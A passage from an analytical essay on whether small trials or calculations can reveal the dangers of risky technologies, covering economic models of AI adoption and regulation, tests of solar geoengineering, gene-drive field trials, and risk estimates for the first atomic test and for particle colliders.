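Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover the harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any damage before the second. If half the economy adopts harmful AI in the first period, the chance of noticing is one half.

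Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and the discount factor is 0.95. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 33 percent. If adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, a planner should adopt it everywhere if the chance is below about 49 percent. At 40 percent, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But the expected gain in the second period is 0.57, because she will continue only if AI has turned out to be harmless.

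If the planner can't reverse adoption, she should adopt AI in only part of the economy, because with a trial on the whole economy she would learn whether AI is harmful too late to act on it. At a 30 percent chance of harm, she should adopt it in about 59 percent of the economy, while a planner who couldn't learn would adopt it everywhere. At 35 percent, she should adopt it in about 46 percent, while a planner who couldn't learn wouldn't adopt it at all. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's proofs. The solutions printed in his manuscript contain algebra errors. For example, the printed solution for the 49 percent limit gives 95 percent because it has a minus sign where there should be a plus.

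Gans also works out what happens in his model if a laboratory can find the harm without anyone adopting AI, an assumption close to Acemoglu and Lensman's. The table compares first-period adoption with what a planner who couldn't learn at all would choose. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more.

| How people learn of the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
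|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

An optimist who faces an irreversible step should slow down whether she learns by trying or by waiting. This is the most robust argument for caution in the table. A pessimist who can learn only by using AI should go further than she would if she could learn nothing. If she stopped all use, as people who fear a technology often want to do, she would never find out whether she was right.

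Gans doubts laboratory tests mainly because people adapt. A test can show a product's direct effect, but not what happens once everybody has changed their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave when a whole country uses it. Conversely, generative AI may demotivate students when it first undermines their exams but help them later as a personal tutor, so a cautious regulator might hold back something useful.

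Gans's model also supports part of Wildavsky's case for resilience. Gans considers investments that reduce the damage after it appears, such as social insurance for people who lose their jobs or better cybersecurity. These make AI safer to adopt, but they also make finding the harm early less valuable, since the harm matters less. So when people learn by using AI and can reverse its adoption, investing in resilience is a substitute for adopting it sooner in order to learn. Gans would also fund several competing designs, because a regulator who discovers a fault needs something else to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of reactor and alternatives that might have been safer fell behind.

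The model's weak point is the link it assumes between the scale of use and what the planner learns. If harm shows up in proportion to use, the planner learns almost nothing from a tiny trial and has to adopt the technology on a large scale to find out more. Traffic smog is a harm of this kind. Other harms show up in a few dozen volunteers, so a much smaller first step would be enough to detect them.

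### Compulsory tests and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume, at the other extreme, that a test on a vanishingly small group reveals all the harm. In their model, a single developer decides how novel an algorithm to build, and more novel algorithms have more uncertain side effects. The developer suffers from those side effects like any household but ignores the harm to everyone else. In a population of 99 households and one developer, she considers one hundredth of the total harm. She therefore releases untested algorithms with up to a hundred times the uncertainty that a planner would accept.

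Making the developer pay for all the harm would fix this, but companies can go bankrupt. If the most she can lose is her revenue, the most harmful outcomes cost her no more than moderately harmful ones, so she is too willing to skip the test. Liability still works once a test has revealed how harmful the algorithm is. If damages would take all her revenue, she would earn nothing by releasing the algorithm and would suffer her own share of the harm, so she withdraws it. The economists therefore recommend making the test compulsory and holding developers liable afterwards. This comes close to the best possible outcome if testing takes up only a small part of the product's life.

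A reliable test can also justify bolder research. The planner always wants less novelty than the developer when there is no such test, but she may want more when there is one, because she can withdraw whatever turns out badly. Safety rules therefore don't have to slow innovation, though this depends on a test that misses nothing.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) rewrote the model under the same title, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and changed the recommendation. In the new version, a small test may produce no information. Its chance of success is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number that guarantees a result, and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test with κ/4 users succeeds half the time. Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, because an algorithm's short-run effects are only a noisy guide to its long-run effects.

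More importantly, developers may now honestly believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. Liability then fails, because developers who expect no harm don't expect to pay damages. An upfront tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should directly limit the number of users during a test and then decide whether to approve the product. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of such a test.

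This conclusion depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk, as the economists do. A rule that gives the regulator the final decision naturally does well by that measure. If the regulator overestimates the risk, the same rule will keep out useful products, as Wildavsky warned. The economists' argument shows how to make an optimistic developer act on the regulator's estimate, but doesn't show that this estimate is better than the developer's.

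They discuss irreversible release only in a few lines, although most of their scheme no longer applies in that case. If nobody can withdraw an algorithm after the first period, the regulator should permit it when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and otherwise forbid it, with no option of a trial. This treats every release as a full commitment. In Gans's model, by contrast, a partial release is irreversible only for the part of the economy that adopted the technology, so people can still use what they learn to protect the rest.

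### A speed limit

People learn something about most technologies both by using them and as time passes, and the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo have built a model that allows for both kinds of learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), dealt only with learning by doing. They asked what a regulator should do if she doesn't know what a developer will learn or how quickly. The danger they identify is weak optimism. If a harm would be rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, most of the time nothing happens, and each quiet stretch makes the developer slightly more confident. The developer may always be just confident enough to continue, even when a regulator with the same information would want to stop. Under a simple tax on research, the resulting losses can grow without limit.

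Their remedy is a hard quota. Up to the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so she has good reason to stop if she privately discovers a problem. At the quota she must stop, however confident she is. This limits the "no news is good news" reasoning in the other models, which is sound for a planner who cares about everyone but dangerous when a company that gains more from success than it loses from failure follows it.

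*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. A company now chooses how far to scale up the technology at each date, and it can never scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting, but scaling up risks permanent harm and waiting delays the gains. The company may also learn things the regulator doesn't know.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have scaled up by each date. The regulator raises or holds the cap as public evidence comes in. Suppose full deployment is level 10 and the cap is 2 in the first year and 4 in the second. If bad news arrives in the second year, society has to live permanently with level 4 instead of level 10. If the news is good, society has lost some of the gains from those two years.

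The regulator sets the caps by working out which path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. No rule can guarantee her a better result than that path, because the company might know nothing that she doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit never does worse. A company can depart from the path only by going more slowly, and since it wants the technology more than society does, any reason good enough to slow it down would also be good enough for society. The regulator therefore gets the best worst-case guarantee without knowing how the company learns or exactly how selfish it is. She also has no reason to abandon the rule later, and they show that when the technology has finitely many levels, no other rule has both properties.

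The proof assumes that the company always wants to move faster than society does. That is a fair assumption about a firm that takes most of the profit and bears little of the harm. It fails for products such as a vaccine against a rare disease, which may benefit society more than the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then move too slowly, and a speed limit would not help.

A slower pace can also give people time to fix problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology may become safe as people develop laws, vaccines or better safety methods, and they find that a speed limit is still the best rule. Many people who want to slow AI development want time to fix problems at least as much as time to learn. But the extra time helps in this way only if somebody does the work. Otherwise, a pause is like the wait in the worked example that reveals nothing.

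### What the models leave out

None of these models treats human extinction as a special case. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the worst damage is five times a sector's output, and a planner always remains to switch the remaining sectors back. They report that a model by the economist Charles Jones includes extinction. In that model, the answer depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and whether there is an upper limit to how good life can get.

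The worked example shows why extinction matters more for trials than for waiting. If the harm in the bad case is 3,000 instead of 300, waiting for the truth is still worth 85.5, because people who learn that the technology is harmful never deploy it. A perfectly contained trial is still worth 82.5. A 1 percent chance that containment fails and the full harm follows lowers the trial's value by about 3, which is tolerable. But if the harm is 300,000, the same chance lowers its value by about 300, which makes the trial a terrible idea. For the worst technologies, how well people can contain a trial matters more than how much they can learn from it, and they take the same risk again with every further trial.

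Guerreiro and colleagues also model only one country, though they say that countries need to cooperate when harm crosses borders. Suppose two countries face the choice in the worked example, and both suffer the full 300 if either deploys a harmful technology. If both wait and learn the truth, each gets 85.5. If only one deploys at once, it gets 60 and the one that waits gets 55.5. A country should therefore wait if it expects its rival to wait, but deploy if it is more than 85 percent sure that its rival will deploy. If neither trusts the other to wait, both may deploy and get only 60 each.

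This is more hopeful than people usually assume technological races are, because each country would want to keep an agreement to wait as long as it believed the other was doing the same. But the numbers don't include any advantage from being first. If deploying before the rival were worth an extra 30, each country would deploy regardless of what it expected the other to do, and an agreement would need enforcement.

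Enforcing a limit requires somebody to observe how far a technology has scaled up. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sees the company's level at every date, and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator can count licences. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them. A limit on licences doesn't affect a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratories or one that somebody has already copied.

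## Can a small trial stand in for full deployment?

The contained trial did well in the worked example because it revealed whether the technology was harmful while doing little harm itself. That only works if a small use of the technology behaves like a large one, which isn't the case for solar geoengineering or gene drives. A small release of reflective particles is too unlike the full programme to reveal how that programme would affect the climate. Gene drives can spread on their own, so even a small release of animals may grow into the full programme.

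### Cooling the planet with particles

In the most studied form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas would react with water vapour and other chemicals to form tiny droplets, which would spread around the globe and reflect a little sunlight back into space. Rain would soon wash the droplets out at lower altitudes, as BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* explains. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans.

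Volcanoes have shown that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the planet. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there in 1991, and the planet was about half a degree Celsius cooler the next year. It is much less clear how much sulphur a lasting programme would need and how it would affect rainfall.

The climate scientist Alan Robock argued that only something close to the full programme could settle those questions. He published an early version of the argument on the blog RealClimate in 2009 and developed it with three co-authors the following year. One reason they gave was that year-to-year variation in the weather would hide the effect of a small release. Two volcanoes, Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009, each put between one and two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Scientists could observe the clouds well but couldn't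 detect any effect on the climate.

In climate simulations, holding off global warming for a few decades took about 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, equivalent to one Pinatubo eruption every four years. Robock and his co-authors thought a test would have to run at about this rate for a decade. The simulations also showed less summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water supplies for more than two billion people.

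| Release | Amount | Compared with 5 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest "small-scale" outdoor experiment | 1 tonne | one five-millionth |
| Largest "intermediate" experiment | 1,000 tonnes | one five-thousandth |
| Kasatochi, 2008 | 1.5 million tonnes | 30 percent |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | 20 million tonnes | 4 times |

The experiment sizes come from POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office. Even the largest intermediate experiment would release only about 1/1,500 as much as the Kasatochi eruption, whose effect on the climate nobody could detect.

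The other reason is that droplets would grow larger in a lasting programme than in a small trial. Sulphur dioxide sprayed into clean air forms new, small droplets. A lasting programme would spray into air that already contained droplets, and some of the new material would make those grow. Larger droplets cool the planet less per tonne, so the programme would need more sulphur than the clean-air test suggested. To find out how much more, researchers would have to keep spraying into an existing cloud, and they couldn't confine such a cloud to one place.

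### What a partial deployment could show

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues gave the best reply to Robock in *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), where they asked how long a test of a given strength would have to last. They measured strength in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a programme to cancel that warming would have to reflect about as much. In a climate model, they dimmed and brightened the sun in regular cycles and compared the response with the model's natural variability. A regular on-and-off pattern is easier to detect than a slow change, which could be mistaken for ordinary warming or cooling.

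They found that the relative error in the measured response after N years is

error = 1 / (s × u × √N),

where u is the strength of the test and s measures how clearly the response stands out from natural variation. For the average temperature of the planet, s is 0.83, so a test of 1 watt per square metre takes about 20 years to measure the response to within roughly 25 percent. For rainfall over India, s is only 0.27, and the same test needs more than 50 years to get within 50 percent. Halving the strength of a test makes it take four times as long.

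A shorter, weaker test could still rule out some extreme results. Ten years at 0.4 watts per square metre, about a tenth of what would cancel a doubling of carbon dioxide, would be enough to set a rough upper limit on how much the full programme would cool the planet. If researchers then estimated that cooling at 2°C, they could be 90 percent confident that the real figure was below 3.5°C. That margin is wide, but knowing that the climate was not much more sensitive than expected would be valuable.

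A short test would make the programme look much worse for the monsoon than it would be. Land cools faster than the sea, and the temperature difference between them helps to drive the monsoon. In the model, for each degree of global cooling, a two-year cycle changed Indian rainfall up to seven times as much as a slow, lasting change did. For the same reason, Pinatubo's single burst of sulphur is a poor guide to decades of steady spraying, though critics of geoengineering often cite the weak Asian monsoon in the summer after the eruption.

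MacMynowski and colleagues also admit that no short test can reveal effects that take many decades to appear, such as changes in ocean circulation. Their simulations dimmed the sun instead of adding particles, so they do not address Robock's point about droplet growth. Real droplets also take a year or more to fall out of the air, so nobody could switch the cooling on and off as sharply as in the model.

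Robock was right that a test of the climate's response would already be a kind of deployment, though he was too pessimistic in saying that only a full-scale test would do. MacMynowski and colleagues themselves call their tests "sub-scale deployment", and 1 watt per square metre is more than a quarter of what would cancel a doubling of carbon dioxide. Everyone on Earth would be part of the test, and there would be no control group. In most places it would take over 50 years to detect a local change in temperature with confidence, and longer for rain. If a farmer's crops failed in the sixth year, neither the farmer nor the people running the test could show whether it was to blame.

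One of the worst dangers of full deployment would hardly appear in a test. If a programme stopped after hiding decades of warming, that warming would return within a few years. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, considers this unlikely in normal times, because people would have strong reasons to keep spraying. He worries about a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops the flights and the heat returns while people are already struggling. A ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square metre would hide at most about a quarter of a degree, based on the climate model's sensitivity. Its organisers could probably stop it safely, but they would learn little about stopping a programme that was hiding two or three degrees.

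### Why so few outdoor experiments have happened

Much smaller experiments can answer narrower questions, such as whether a nozzle works, what size of droplet forms in the first minutes or hours, and how the particles scatter light. Researchers can use the answers to improve their climate models. They can also study what already happens without an experiment. *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (Robock, MacMartin and colleagues, 2013) proposes doing this with volcanic eruptions and with ship tracks, the bright streaks that ships' exhaust leaves in low clouds.

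Two university projects tried to go further. In 2011 the British project SPICE planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon and spray it over a disused airfield in Norfolk. The team postponed the test after campaigners objected, then cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project. Harvard's SCoPEx team wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon at about 20 kilometres and measure the plume. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight that would have tested only the equipment, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

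Neither experiment would have done noticeable physical harm, but opponents feared that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions or commit countries to deployment bit by bit. Robock had a similar worry about larger tests, because companies with money in the programme would lobby to continue it. These concerns are reasonable, but stopping the harmless experiments carries a risk too. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that if governments want the option of geoengineering by 2050, somebody has to start testing decades earlier, or governments will have to decide without the results. If a government then turned to geoengineering in an emergency, its deployment would also be its first large test, and would affect everybody.

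Small-scale outdoor work has resumed. In October 2026 a research balloon flew from Esrange, the Swedish base that the SCoPEx team had hoped to use. It carried a German student experiment on how chalk dust changes sunlight in the stratosphere, according to the German space agency's press release *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026). The British funding agency ARIA is paying for five small outdoor experiments, and POST estimates that worldwide spending on the field was about $340 million from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. The UK government supports research but has no plans to deploy.

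The American startup Make Sunsets already launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Mathur (2026) notes in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that by 2025 the company had reported releasing about a tenth of a tonne into the stratosphere. That is one fifty-millionth of the annual amount in Robock's full programme. In December, Kloosterman (2026) reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company had 13 months of cash left.

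Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is better funded, with $75 million raised, and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its chief executive has said its particle is as safe as flour, but in April 2026 the company was still keeping the composition secret until it had a patent, as Clubic's *Cette startup à 60 millions de dollars veut bloquer le soleil* reports. Outside scientists can't learn much from a trial without knowing what the particle is.

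Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide there, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed to what Clubic calls a de facto moratorium on deployment, but no binding treaty covers research. The European Union is offering €35 million for work on detecting such programmes and tracing who is behind them.

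Scientists disagree about what should come next. Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field, yet more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that sixty years of research have not settled whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Her organisation has listed 45 pieces of research that it thinks would help settle the question. This is a sensible way to plan, but some of the research may require a test that is itself a partial deployment.

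### How a gene drive spreads

An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random, so a new gene inserted into one copy normally reaches half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. It carries the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In cells that will become eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the copy that lacks the drive. The cell often repairs the cut by using the copy with the drive as a template, which gives it a second copy of the drive. If this worked every time, all of the animal's offspring would inherit the drive.

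Sometimes the cell repairs the cut differently and leaves a mutation that prevents the tool from cutting there again. Descendants with that mutation are resistant to the drive. Some researchers had hoped that resistance would stop a drive from spreading after an accidental release. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used mathematical models to test this in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*.

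Let P be the share of cuts that copy the drive, and f the number of offspring a carrier has compared with an ordinary animal. A drive that starts out rare will tend to spread if

f × (1 + P) > 1.

Suppose the drive costs its carriers 10 percent of their offspring and half of the cuts copy it. Then f is 0.9 and P is 0.5, and a rare drive multiplies by 1.35 each generation, reaching about 20 times as many copies after ten generations. An ordinary gene with the same cost multiplies by 0.9 each generation and falls to about a third of its original number over the same period. In the drives that researchers had reported by then, P ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could cost its carriers more than a quarter of their offspring and still spread.

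This formula leaves out chance, which matters when there are only a few animals. Noble and colleagues simulated releasing 15 drive animals into a population of 500, with the same values of f and P. On average, the drive peaked at roughly 35 percent of all gene copies before resistance reduced it. Even so, the drive itself had created many of the resistant mutations, and most of the population ended up permanently altered. Releasing ten animals almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. Mosquitoes would need a few dozen, because each mating produces more surviving young and chance plays a larger part.

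They then linked five populations of 100 animals each and released the drive in one of them. An average of one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive almost certain to escape to another population. A field trial on a remote island could therefore become an international release if a few animals got onto a boat.

The models cover only drives that alter a population. A drive meant to wipe out a population might kill off its carriers before they reached another population. Laboratory animals may also do badly in the wild or fail to find mates, and the simulations leave out most of the local ecology. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives would probably do little ecological damage. They worried more that an unauthorised release would turn the public against the technology and delay work on malaria, and that many people could die as a result.

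### Phased trials and the step that differs

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies recommended developing gene drives in phases: preparation, laboratory work, field research, staged release into the environment, and monitoring. It judged that nobody yet knew enough to justify a release, but supported laboratory studies and tightly controlled field trials. European rules for modified organisms also work step by step. This approach makes sense if developers can stop at one phase while they decide about the next, as a drug company can. Noble and colleagues warned that a self-spreading drive might spread beyond a field trial before developers had decided whether to release it.

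Target Malaria, a research consortium that wants to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes in Africa, started with mosquitoes that carry no drive. In 2019 it released several thousand modified males in a village in Burkina Faso. They were sterile, so they could not pass on the modification. In August 2025 it released a second strain, which was fertile and produced mostly male offspring but could not spread through the wild population on its own. Later that month the government suspended the project. As of 2025, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild.

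A team can still learn from these early releases how far its mosquitoes fly, how long they live, and whether villagers and regulators will accept the work. But the releases reveal very little about how a drive would spread, because neither strain could spread that way. Releasing more sterile males would never show how quickly resistance to a drive evolves in wild mosquitoes, or where the drive would stop.

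### Drives that stay where people put them

Some biologists have tried to solve this by designing gene drives that stop spreading on their own. In a split drive, the cutting tool and the guide that directs it sit in different places in the animal's DNA. At least one part spreads only by ordinary inheritance, so the drive runs down as that part becomes rare. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which drives the next. Nothing drives the first part, so it disappears, followed by the second and then the rest, until the drive stops.

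*Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) models another kind of gene drive, which can have a threshold frequency below which it dies out. The drive disables a gene that the animal needs and supplies a working replacement. Offspring that inherit the disabled gene without the replacement die, and these deaths favour the drive more as it becomes more common.

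Suppose the threshold is 40 percent. A team could release enough animals carrying the drive to make up 60 percent of an island's population, and the drive would spread through the rest of the population. If a few of these animals reached the mainland, they would make up perhaps 1 percent of the population there, and the drive would die out. The team could end the trial by releasing ordinary animals until the drive on the island fell below 40 percent. The island release could therefore serve as a trial that can be stopped, at least if the threshold in the wild is close to the one in the model.

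A common alternative is to let the drive spread and then release a second one to undo the damage. This is a weaker safeguard. According to *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, the second drive would replace the population again, and the new population would still carry the cutting system in its genes.

The local designs are especially attractive where people want to remove a species from one place and keep it elsewhere. New Zealand wants to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that a self-spreading drive might spread beyond the country. Possums are a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia, where the law protects them.

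Much of a gene drive's appeal for malaria control is that a small release could cover a continent cheaply. A local drive gives up that advantage, and one with a threshold needs a large release in every region. If developers tested a local drive and then deployed a self-spreading one, the trial would support claims about the parts the two drives share, such as whether the cargo gene blocks the parasite, but it would provide little evidence about spread.

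### When a result carries over

Before relying on a small trial, people need to check that it includes whatever would cause the harm in full deployment. A trial that sprays into clean air leaves out the growth of existing droplets, and one that releases sterile mosquitoes leaves out inheritance. Repeating either trial would not fix this. Drug trials mostly avoid the problem because they test one body at a time.

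The trial also has to last as long as the slowest effect that people care about, unless they have a model to extrapolate from a shorter trial. MacMynowski and colleagues' result for Indian rain shows why such extrapolation needs caution. A two-year cycle and a lasting programme involve the same sunlight, land and ocean, but their effects on rain per degree of cooling can differ by a factor of seven, so simply scaling up the short test would give a precise but very wrong answer.

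Making a trial more like full use until both conditions hold also makes its harms more like those of full use. To study the climate's response to geoengineering, the largest intermediate experiment would use 1,000 tonnes, which is too little to reveal anything, while the millions of tonnes that might reveal something would affect everyone. For a self-spreading gene drive, the difference between a trial too small to be informative and one with the harms of full use may be only a few dozen animals.

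Developers can sometimes solve this problem by choosing a version of the technology that is deployed through many separate small uses. A threshold drive on one island is a fair trial for the same drive on the next island, as long as the animals and their surroundings are similar. This approach is close to Collingridge's preference for many small power stations over one huge one, and it also costs more. A programme to cool the whole planet can't be split up, so any decision to start one would rest heavily on climate models that nobody had been able to check at full scale.

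## Can calculation replace a trial?

Before the first atomic bomb test and the start-up of two large particle colliders, people raised the possibility that the first trial might destroy the Earth. Physicists had little except calculation to judge the risk. They went ahead each time without destroying the Earth, but how much credit the calculations deserve depends on how they worked and how wrong they could have been.

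### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later studied it in more detail.

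The fullest account of the reasoning is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They wrote it a year after the first test, so the physicists who approved the test relied on earlier and probably rougher versions.

A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the heat escapes. Most of the heat escapes as radiation. Hot nuclei collide with electrons and speed them up, and the fast electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. This radiation carries the energy away without heating the next layer, because air is so transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the energy gains and losses over a wide range of temperatures. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the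 gains at every temperature.

*The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reports that fusion in air at 11 billion kelvin would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost. The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter and is smallest at around 120 billion kelvin, where the losses are only about 1.6 times the gains.

That margin would be thin if a bomb could heat the air to that temperature, but no bomb could come close. Real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees. The fire would also need a ball of hot air more than 50 metres in radius to start, because fusion products would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. By a rough calculation, heating that much air to 120 billion kelvin would take the complete fission of about a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. Even with a big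 enough bomb, hot electrons would lose more energy by colliding with the radiation, and the three physicists expected this to put the fire out.

They still allowed for a remote chance that the atmosphere would burn in some less simple way than their model assumed. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

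Later work removed most of the doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the sea contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does, igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

### Compton's three in a million

The popular story that Compton calculated the risk at three in a million and accepted it comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. In the same conversation, he told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

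The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked into the figure. His paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, since Compton never corrected her. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible.

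Bethe was right about the physics, but Compton had to decide with the knowledge of 1945. For the same reason, Bostrom counts igniting the atmosphere as an existential risk at the time. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million is therefore still interesting as a statement of the risk he would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit comes to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The expected loss is much larger if people who had yet to be born count as well.

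### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons. The forecast was five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and four to eight according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Later that month another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times its original forecast.

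The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. They counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. They treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a flawed model. The designers understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high, but they still left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

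This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that in modern Los Alamos calculations lithium-7 plays only a minor part in the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with their own codes and got similar results. So the early data on lithium-7 didn't cause the error, though they were poor. A paper published on the day of the test put one route to tritium at about a seventh of the modern value. Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, suspect that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be known. They cite an internal report for the details, so outsiders can't easily check them.

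If they are right, Castle Bravo gives even more reason to be careful with calculations. Some of the best physicists misjudged the yield of a device they had designed by a factor of two or three. People then settled on a neat explanation and repeated it for about seventy years, including in a paper about expert error.

An error of that size would have wiped out the factor of 1.6 in LA-602. It would not have wiped out the other margin, because a bomb three times as powerful as expected would still have been hundreds of thousands of times too small to ignite the air. So one test of a safety calculation is whether its margin is much larger than the errors people usually make in that field.

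The two calculations also served different purposes. The bomb designers wanted the most accurate forecast possible, which could easily be too high or too low. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted only a limit that the true value would not exceed, and they could make that limit safer by exaggerating every uncertain number in the same direction. A limit is usually easier to calculate, but this approach works only if people know which direction is dangerous.

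### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven on Long Island, smashed heavy nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, collides protons and lead nuclei at higher energies. Before each machine started, people worried about three possible disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Or it might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a third kind of quark as well as the two found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the planet.

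Most physicists found the theoretical case against all three convincing, and they also had observational evidence, which the bomb designers lacked. Particles from space called cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at energies well above those in any collider. If such collisions destroyed worlds, astronomers should see signs of it in the sky.

The comparison isn't exact. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed and may break up or pass through. Two beams that meet head-on can leave a slow strangelet, which would have more chance to grow. One group of physicists, whom Kent calls DDH after their initials, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets they produced, and some would end up in newly forming stars and make them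 explode. The number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often this can happen. Another group, BJSW, relied on the Moon's survival.

| Evidence | Largest risk it leaves open, over ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | about 0.1 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

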